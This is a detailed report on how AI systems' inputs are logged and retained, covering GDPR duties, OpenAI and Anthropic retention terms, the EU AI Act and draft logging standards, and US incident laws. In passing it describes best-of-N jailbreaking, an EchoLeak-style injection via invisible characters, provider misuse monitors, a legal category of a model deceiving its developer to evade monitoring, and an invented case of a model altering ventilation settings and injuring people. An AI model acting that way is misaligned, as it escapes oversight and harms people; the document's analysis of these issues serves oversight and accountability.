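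*Storage limitation* means that the insurer may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't specify a period, so the insurer has to choose one and be able to defend it. It can start with its complaint history. Suppose that, of 200 past complaints, 60 arrived within 30 days of the event and 180 within six months. Keeping inputs for 30 days would have covered 30 percent of complaints, and six months would have covered 90 percent. Covering the last 20 might mean keeping every customer's medical details for years, which is hard to justify. Other laws can set a minimum, such as the EU AI Act's six months for certain logs.

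People also have a right to *erasure*, which lets them ask the insurer to delete data about them. The insurer normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim, so a customer who is suing over the missed deadline can't force it to delete the record of that call. A neighbour who is mentioned in one email and has nothing to do with any dispute has a much stronger case for deletion.

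Finding the neighbour's data is often harder than deciding whether to delete it. The insurer's sample record is filed under an employee's code and a conversation number, so someone has to search the text of every stored message for the neighbour's name. A scanned page can't be searched unless software has converted it to text. The insurer can't search an encrypted compaction summary from OpenAI, so it may have to delete the whole item. More copies may remain in backups, the gateway's log or a monitoring service.

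The insurer can delete the content without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the hashes. If it added a secret random value to the content before hashing, it should delete that value too, so that nobody can practically link the remaining hash to the neighbour.

The GDPR requires an additional legal ground for processing health details, and the insurer must have one for keeping the log as well as for handling the claim. Trade secrets are mostly a matter for contracts. A business customer's contract might require deletion after 60 days, regardless of the insurer's general schedule.

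### What providers keep by default

The insurer's schedule covers only the insurer's own copies. OpenAI keeps two kinds of data from its API. It uses *abuse monitoring logs*, which may contain prompts and responses, to help enforce its rules. *Application state* is data that a feature stores in order to work, such as an earlier response that the next request refers to.

| OpenAI API feature | Abuse monitoring logs | Application state |
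|---|---|---|
| Responses | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Uploaded files | Up to 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the customer sets |
| Audio transcription | None | None |

OpenAI may keep abuse monitoring logs for longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

Approved customers can have zero data retention instead. OpenAI then leaves their content out of the abuse monitoring logs and doesn't store responses, even if a customer requests it. Some data is still kept, however. Conversations and uploaded files stay until someone deletes them. Encrypted data that speeds up repeated requests may stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.

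Anthropic has similar exceptions. It keeps files that a customer uploads for reuse until the customer deletes them, and it caches some data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for answers in a fixed format. If the insurer had uploaded the letter this way, an investigator might still find the file at Anthropic months later. The file would show what the letter contained, but not which pages or emails the insurer's software included in the request.

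### The 2026 dispute over zero retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping the models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Forrester pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models and that customers could not opt out. Earlier Claude models were unaffected.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stored conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open them in some cases, such as after an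 automated flag. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required keeping them.

Many customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That seems too strong as a general statement, since the GDPR doesn't forbid a supplier to hold data for 30 days for a proper purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections. A company that lets another supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some companies also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged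 legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules did not authorize Anthropic's reviewers to see it.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called its data-logging requirement "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic warned that the requirement could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

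On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some risks appear only across several interactions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look for such patterns while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to share the content with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

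Anthropic was already working on something similar. The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote that customers' data would be stored in infrastructure the customers owned, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but any flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

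Both systems have since reached customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to the terms by the consultancy Convective. In late November, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that EFS was in public beta on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and was due to reach Microsoft Foundry later.

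The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the newest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications while they wait for EFS. The insurer's assistant runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't on the list, so an existing zero-retention agreement would still apply. If the insurer switched to Fable 5.2, an assistant for its employees might qualify for the temporary exception, but a chatbot for its customers might not.

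The change could also happen without the insurer's involvement. Forrester warns that any software supplier can start using one of these models overnight. An insurer that buys its assistant from a supplier should therefore have a contract that lists the permitted models and requires notice of any change in retention.

OpenAI's current terms also let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep content in encrypted form that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

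By September, the companies agreed that someone has to keep the data for a while and that the customer can do it. There is a fairly strong case for keeping some data, because software can't compare today's request with last week's unless a record of last week's remains. It is harder to judge whether 30 days is the right period, because neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks the company would miss with a shorter window, such as ten days.

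### What each arrangement leaves for an investigator

The companies designed these systems to catch misuse, and someone investigating an ordinary error may find little in them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record for businesses, and that OpenAI doesn't claim it is one. Gogia adds that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

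| Arrangement | What an investigator may find | Who can refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps data by default | Prompts and responses for about 30 days, or longer after a flag | The provider |
| Zero data retention | Only the deployer's own records, apart from the exceptions | The deployer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Flagged or sampled calls for 30 days; OpenAI has only the type and severity of alerts | The deployer |
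| OpenAI's encrypted storage on its own servers | Flagged or sampled calls | OpenAI, and the deployer if it controls the key |
| Anthropic's EFS, customer's storage | Inputs and outputs in the deployer's cloud account; alerts that contain neither | The deployer |

A court may be able to override a refusal, but it can't restore data that no longer exist.

OpenAI's system would probably have no record of the missed deadline. According to Convective, the software stores a call only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. A wrong date in a claims letter is unlikely to trigger the classifier. Under EFS, the insurer's storage would probably contain the call if the investigator looked in time. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so the insurer might be able to keep it for longer than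 the monitoring requires.

This copy may not contain the full model input. Anthropic describes the data as inputs and outputs, and "inputs" may mean only what the insurer sent, without the wording that Anthropic adds for tools. The insurer can find out by making a test call and comparing the stored copy with its gateway's log.

Storage under the deployer's control has another drawback, which isn't mentioned in the announcements. Dai and colleagues checked their second log against copies that the provider held independently. With zero retention or customer-held storage, the provider has no such copies. The insurer holds every copy of the content, so an insurer under suspicion could delete or withhold them all. According to Convective, OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each stored record, which might show that a record once existed. Otherwise an outsider needs evidence such as a hash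 that the insurer sent to an auditor at the time.

### Keeping less without losing the evidence

One approach is to delete most records quickly and keep the relevant ones for longer after an alert. This works well for attacks that monitoring software catches, but badly for errors that nobody notices at the time, such as a wrong deadline. The insurer should therefore also treat events such as a complaint or an employee's correction of an answer as triggers. Each trigger should preserve the whole conversation and any related runs, since the cause may lie in an earlier call. This still fails if the insurer deletes the record before the complaint arrives.

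A better starting point is to set the retention period by the possible harm. The insurer might keep inputs for claims decisions for six months and inputs for drafting internal emails for 30 days. This fits the GDPR's focus on purpose and avoids keeping thousands of harmless chats because a few calls matter. However, it depends on sorting the calls correctly. If an employee asks about a claim in the general chat window, the software may delete the record on the shorter schedule. Sorting calls by the data they used, such as records from the claims database, is more reliable than sorting them by the window the employee opened.

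Keeping identities in a separate file also helps protect privacy. In the sample record, an engineer who checks why a call failed sees the code u-5813 rather than the employee's name. But the customer's name is still in the letter, and the GDPR treats the coded record as personal data because someone could link it back to a person.

Holding the encryption key gives the insurer control over data that someone else stores. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that Anthropic encrypts certain stored data with a key the customer holds. If the customer disables the key, within about an hour Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* adds that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, so an investigator could see when Anthropic used it.

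If someone deletes one of these keys, Anthropic can't recover the data, so one careless or dishonest administrator could destroy six months of evidence. The insurer should require two people to approve a deletion and impose a waiting period. A key also protects only data written after it takes effect. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace with a key must retain data, so a customer can't both hold a key and have nothing stored.

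In its own log, the insurer could encrypt each claim's records with a separate key. Destroying that key would make every copy of those records unreadable, including those in old backups, without affecting other customers' records.

### How redaction can destroy evidence

*Redaction* removes or masks sensitive details and keeps the rest, but it can also remove the detail that explains an error. Suppose the letter gives a deadline of 5 December, the claims database returns 15 December, and the model answers 15 December. If a redaction program masks dates because some of them are dates of birth, the record will show "[DATE]" in all three places, and the dates will seem to agree.

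Removing names can also hide errors. If the insurer's search added an email from the wrong customer, a reviewer couldn't tell from a log that replaces every name with "[NAME]". Giving each person their own code throughout a record, such as Person 1 and Person 2, would show that the email came from someone else. But codes still hide errors caused by the names themselves, as when the search confuses two customers who are both called Maria Costa.

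In the record of an attack like EchoLeak, a redaction program may mask the email address the attacker used. If it also tidies the text, it may remove the invisible characters that carried the instructions. Masking also changes the tokens, so nobody can replay the original call from a redacted record or check the record against the reported token count.

Redaction programs also miss identifying details. They find a phone number more easily than a phrase such as "the only dentist in our village", which may identify someone just as well. In a scan, the program has to recognise the text and then cover the right part of the image, and handwriting makes both harder.

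It is safer for the insurer to keep the full copy for a limited time and redact only the version it keeps afterwards. Each redacted entry should name the type of detail removed and the version of the program. The insurer can also keep a hash of the original, made with a secret random value, in case the customer later produces the letter.

For the insurer, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

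| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Full inputs for claims decisions | Six months |
| Full inputs for drafting internal emails | 30 days |
| Anything connected with a complaint or alert | Until the matter is closed |
| Redacted copies of claims inputs, for studying repeated faults | Two years |
| The file that links codes to employees' names | Six months for each call, in a separate store |

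The periods are only examples, and the insurer would need to test them against its own complaint history. The two-year copies need the closest review because they still contain personal data if the redaction misses any.

The software that deletes records needs testing as much as the software that writes them. The insurer can invent a customer, run a few calls about that person, and search for the name after the retention period ends. The search should cover backups, the gateway's log and any storage set up for a provider's safety monitoring. A second invented customer, with an open complaint, can test whether the software deletes records that the insurer had promised to keep.

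## What the EU AI Act and its draft logging standards require

Data protection law mostly limits what an organisation may keep. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, instead requires some systems to record what they do. It is much less clear whether that record has to show what a model was shown.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The logging rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. Article 6(1) of the Act covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. This includes some medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, migration and recruitment. A system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical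 task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and finding a deadline in a letter does not involve either.

A recruitment tool is a clearer case because Annex III lists systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). Suppose a software company uses a standard-tier Claude model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, then sells it to employers. Under the Act, the software company is the provider of the high-risk system and the employer is the deployer. Anthropic only supplies a component, so the software company is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements.

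An applicant sends a one-page CV, scanned at 200 dots per inch. Anthropic's servers shrink the page from 1654×2339 pixels to 924×1307, which removes more than two-thirds of the pixels. The CV lists a job from 2013 to 2019 in small print, and the model reads the dates as 2018 to 2019. The vacancy requires five years' experience, so the tool gives the applicant a low score and the employer rejects the application.

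### When the rules start

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the duties to create and keep logs, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. The regulation did not change the wording of the main logging articles (12, 19 and 26).

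Many tools will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market at the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers without adding any logging. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. There is a good argument that it should, since a different model may receive every scan at a different size.

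Under the amending law, Article 12 does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules that apply by August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit Article 12 where existing product law gives equal protection.

Sources give different dates for when Article 73, on serious incidents, begins to apply. It is outside Chapter III, so the postponed dates don't directly affect it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two postponed dates instead. The bank's dates are more useful in practice because Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't start until December 2027.

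### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is short. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
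- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The level of detail must suit the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't define "event", and this part of the article doesn't mention prompts, files or anything else a model might read.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a watchlist. The log must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match.

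This is the only place where Article 12 requires anyone to record input data, and it doesn't cover searches that find no match. If the software fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log includes when the search ran and which database it used, but not the picture. The limit is reasonable on privacy grounds, because keeping every unmatched face would create a large store of pictures of passers-by. The limit also means that investigators can check false matches more easily than missed ones.

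Even the input data that the Act requires to be logged for a match may differ from what the model received. The definition printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. The system includes the software around the model, so if that software crops and shrinks a camera image before the model compares faces, the provider could arguably comply by storing only the original image.

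### Who has to keep the logs

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and two other articles require the logs to be kept. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. If the employer rejects the applicant on 10 January and keeps the log for only six months, the evidence could be gone by 10 July.

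Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. In the recruitment example, the employer might hold a list of scores, and the software company might hold a log of requests. Anthropic might hold copies of the requests, or nothing if the software company has zero data retention. Anthropic is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment tool, so these two articles don't require it to keep anything.

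The software company can try to fill this gap by contract. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act, and a supplier that breaks this rule can face a fine. The software company could use this to ask how Anthropic resizes images and to get notice of changes. A copy of each model input would be harder to demand, because if Article 12 doesn't require that copy, Anthropic could reply that the software company doesn't need it to comply.

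IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The employer could check this before buying the tool by asking the software company for the full log of one test applicant.

### Reporting incidents and giving authorities access

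Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes the definition, which covers failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
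- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident.

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
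| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects the system as evidence, but Article 73 contains no similar rule for the log. Under this article, the software company could let the applicant's record expire, even though it would have to inform the authorities before altering its image-handling code in such an investigation.

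One misread date is probably not a serious incident, because a mistake doesn't necessarily breach anyone's fundamental rights. Repeated errors could be one if the tool misreads scans much more often than digital files, and older or disabled applicants are more likely to send scans. That might be indirect discrimination, which EU employment law prohibits. But the software company could discover the pattern only if its log distinguished scans from other files, and the 15 days would start only once someone became aware of it.

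The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. Its *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, and no final version appears to have followed.

Authorities can also ask for logs without waiting for an incident report. Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority access to logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain documents through the national market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the deployer.

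The amending law gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. With some exceptions, the office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A separate software company sells the recruitment tool built on Claude, so national authorities supervise it. If Anthropic sold its own such tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The office can inspect premises, copy data, and order a company to explain its system or retain any data needed to check compliance. A retention order could stop the next scheduled deletion, but it could not recover an input that the software never saved.

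### ISO/IEC 24970, clause by clause

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970, from the two main international standards bodies, covers AI system logging. A distributor's listing, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, reproduces the draft that went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. ISO sells its standards, and the free preview ends early in clause 6, so public information about the later clauses is limited to their headings and summaries.

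The verbs in an ISO standard matter. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

Clause 5 describes logs in general. A log can include user inputs, camera images, outputs, decisions and error messages, but a system doesn't have to record its inputs. The requirements are narrower. Logging functions must make it possible to connect related events, but only if doing so is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

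The same clause requires the provider to document and justify how it decided which events were relevant and which to log, along with any limits due to privacy or storage. The provider must also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. This documentation could help an auditor. If the software company logs scores but not the pages sent to Claude, its documentation should contain a reason, and the auditor can judge whether the reason is a good one.

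Clause 6 makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. It also comes closest to requiring that inputs be logged, since "inputs or outputs relevant to event detection" shall be logged as often as is feasible and as the risk warrants. If the recruitment tool checks whether each scan is sharp enough to read, the scan is relevant to detecting an event, an illegible page, and there is a fairly strong case that the tool must log it. A tool without that check has no such event to detect, so a less careful provider may have to log less.

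Clause 6 adds that sources of information can include communication between a system and its components. The software company's request to Claude fits this description well. The clause also recommends timestamps and calls for entries to follow the order of events where feasible.

Clause 7 lists the triggers that cause the software to write an entry, in three groups.

| Group | Triggers in the draft | Entry for the misread CV? |
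|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, outcomes of those requests, transmission of user information | Yes, for the request and its outcome |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, logging for model development | Possibly, if monitoring finds a pattern across many applicants |
| Human oversight | Interventions by people | Only if a recruiter steps in |

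An *outlier input* is one that differs sharply from what the system normally receives. A scanned CV would not qualify at most employers because, although hard to read, it is an ordinary document.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises Clause 8, which divides the contents of a log entry into required and recommended information. An entry contains error codes, messages, severity levels and the software's response to the error, such as retrying or alerting someone. It also contains timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user IDs. Most of this describes failures that the software detects. When Claude returned "2018 to 2019", the software received a well-formed answer, so it had no error to report.

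Clause 9 covers storage and access, with separate provisions for third parties, AI users and AI providers. According to VDE, organisations should keep logs long term only where law or regulation requires it, and should back those logs up securely. A third party can have access if it has permission and can guarantee to store the data securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. An expert working for the rejected applicant might meet those conditions, but the standard wouldn't oblige the employer to give permission.

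Annex A offers a sample data structure. It is informative, which in ISO's terms means that nobody has to use it.

### How prEN 18229-1 fits in

The European standards bodies are writing a companion, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). VDE reports that the draft's logging part covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to record for monitoring after sale, and what deployers need to monitor. It also specifies what the instructions for use should contain and has special provisions for remote biometric identification.

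The draft distinguishes internal changes to a system, such as a drop in performance, from external ones, such as a new group of users. If applicants began photographing their CVs with phones, the change would be external, and a provider following the draft would have to consider whether to log it.

According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, while the European standard refers to it and adds an annex that matches the European standard's own clauses to the articles of the AI Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the matching legal requirements, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. The split between the two documents follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid writing the same standard twice.

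Neither standard appears finished as of early December 2026. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated page from Germany's standards body, still lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. It gives the title as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so the international edition may come out before the European one. iTeh lists 14 June 2027 as the forecast date for European publication, less than six months before the logging rules start for recruitment tools.

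The wording may also have changed since the public draft, because ISO has normally dealt with comments from the earlier vote by the final-draft stage. The clauses above are a good guide for someone building a log now, but they are not the final text.

### What the log would show about the CV

A log that plausibly meets a narrow reading of Article 12 might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Event |
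|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Received cv_4471.pdf, one page |
| 09:14:03 | Sent page to the reading model |
| 09:14:08 | Reading complete, no errors |
| 09:14:09 | Score 41 out of 100; the shortlist requires 60 |
| 11:32:40 | Recruiter r-12 confirmed the rejection |

An investigator could tell from the log that the tool handled the application and that a person confirmed the result, but would find no sign that the tool misread a date.

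The mistake is harder to find because such tools work in several steps. Punzi and colleagues, who wrote their paper with staff from an Italian bank, describe a typical recruitment system. The software extracts text from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides. The misreading happens at the first step, and every later step uses the extracted text. If the software company logged only the input to the scoring step, the investigator would find "2018 to 2019" and a low score, and might conclude that the tool had worked properly.

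More detailed logs would answer more questions.

| Added to the log | What it would reveal | Does the Act or either draft require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted text | The tool turned 2013 into 2018 | Arguably, if the provider's risk assessment covers reading errors |
| The model's name and the page's size before and after shrinking | The page lost more than two-thirds of its pixels | Arguably, if the risk assessment covers legibility |
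| The page image that reached the model | Whether a person could still read the date | Not explicitly |
| Whether the recruiter opened the original CV | Whether anyone had a chance to catch the error | Not explicitly |

The software company needs the page image to choose a remedy. If the date is blurred, the company should send larger images. If the date is legible, larger images may not help, and the company might need a different model or a second check on dates. The company can be sure of having the page image only if it shrinks the page itself before sending it.

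So a log could satisfy the Act and the public parts of both drafts without recording what the model received. A provider that listed illegible scans as a risk would probably have to log more.

### Are event logs enough?

The wording of Article 12 supports the view that event logs are enough. It explicitly requires input data to be logged only for remote biometric identification. That special rule would add very little if Article 12 already required every high-risk system to keep its inputs.

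The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. The AI Act works largely like product safety law, which aims more to find faults in a product than to settle individual disputes. A count of rejections by file type might reveal more about such faults than any single CV. Event logs also hold less personal data, which helps with data minimisation under the GDPR. If the employer still has the original CV, an investigator may be able to recompute how much the page shrank.

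That last point holds only if the employer keeps the CV for as long as the log and the log names the exact model.

More fundamentally, a risk-based log works best for failures that someone predicted. The introduction to the ISO draft concedes that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". If the software company never considered small print in scans, it would have had no reason to log page sizes, and its first serious complaint would concern something the log left out. Stored inputs don't have this weakness, because an investigator can later examine them for details that nobody thought to log.

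Article 73 also requires providers to investigate serious incidents. This seems hard to do well without the inputs, and a provider that can't explain an incident will have trouble correcting it. However, the duty to investigate doesn't require providers to store every input in advance.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log with full inputs and outputs would fall short. According to the paper, many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems work together, such as confusion about who is responsible or a human check that exists only on paper. It proposes that logs also record:

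- when authority passes between a person and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it actually plays
- the points at which a person checks its work
- attempts to correct misunderstandings
- signs that the person and the system are working from the same facts
- who owns the final decision

The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information on refunds.

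In the recruitment example, the entry for recruiter r-12 shows a click at 11:32. The proposed log might also show whether the recruiter had looked at the CV or only at the score. If r-12 confirmed 80 rejections in two minutes, the employer has a problem with its human review, which better images won't solve.

The paper's legal argument, that event logs don't conform to Article 12 for high-risk work of this kind, is weaker. Article 12 requires a log to identify the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, so its wording counts against compulsory interaction records as well as compulsory input records. The paper also assumes that current logs typically contain inputs and outputs, but common monitoring tools leave them out by default. An employer that added the paper's proposal to such a tool would know who approved the rejection but not what Claude had read.

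The law is more plausibly read as requiring only event logs. But keeping only those would be a poor choice for someone building a recruitment tool, because a one-page CV costs almost nothing to store for six months and may be the only way to explain a rejection. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 12, which could settle how much detail a log needs.

### What the code of practice adds for general-purpose models

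The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover these reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details of this reporting. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

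The code describes what a company should report so that the AI Office can reconstruct an incident, including the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events that led to the harm. The company should also analyse the root cause by describing the outputs that contributed and the factors behind them, including the inputs used. The code is more explicit about inputs than anything in Article 12 outside biometrics. Companies should keep their incident documents for at least five years.

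These commitments take effect only after a company learns of an incident, and they cover what it knows to the best of its ability. They don't require the company to store the input to every call in case of an incident. The code also has little legal force. The recitals to the EU's amending law describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and note that following one creates no presumption of conformity.

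One misread CV would almost certainly not lead to a report under the code. But suppose Claude misread thousands of scans across many recruitment tools, and this amounted to a serious incident. If the customers behind those tools had zero data retention, Anthropic would have to ask them for the inputs, and a customer that had kept only event logs could send only times, file names and scores.

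## Record-keeping rules outside the EU AI Act

US state laws on the most advanced AI require developers to report serious incidents, but not to keep the inputs that led to them. Rules on policing, hiring and finance come closer to requiring an input record, because officials in those fields have long required organisations to keep records and have begun applying that duty to AI.

### Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

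Three US states regulate *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's rules on safety frameworks and audits don't apply until 2028.

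All three laws require a developer to report a *critical safety incident*, which they define in almost the same words. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
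- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Illinois also allows 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

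The report can be very short. The states' reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. This invented example could be a complete report: "On 3 March 2027, during internal use, we lost control of a model. It changed the settings of a laboratory's ventilation system, and two people were injured. This qualifies as loss of control causing bodily injury."

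An investigator could not tell from this what the model had been shown, and the reporting rules don't require the developer to attach or preserve the inputs. A developer that deletes prompts after 30 days could report on day 15 and delete the evidence on day 30, unless a lawsuit or another law required it to keep the prompts.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the purpose of such short reports is to ensure that severe events are tracked and addressed promptly. A developer can write three sentences well before it knows the cause, and all three states let it amend the report later. However, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as one of the things California still has to do.

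Few people can read the reports. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has an online portal for developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office and the attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries.

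### Ways these laws could still lead to a log

The five-year retention period in SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies to documents. A developer that redacts part of a safety document before publishing it must keep the redacted information for five years. Illinois has the same rule.

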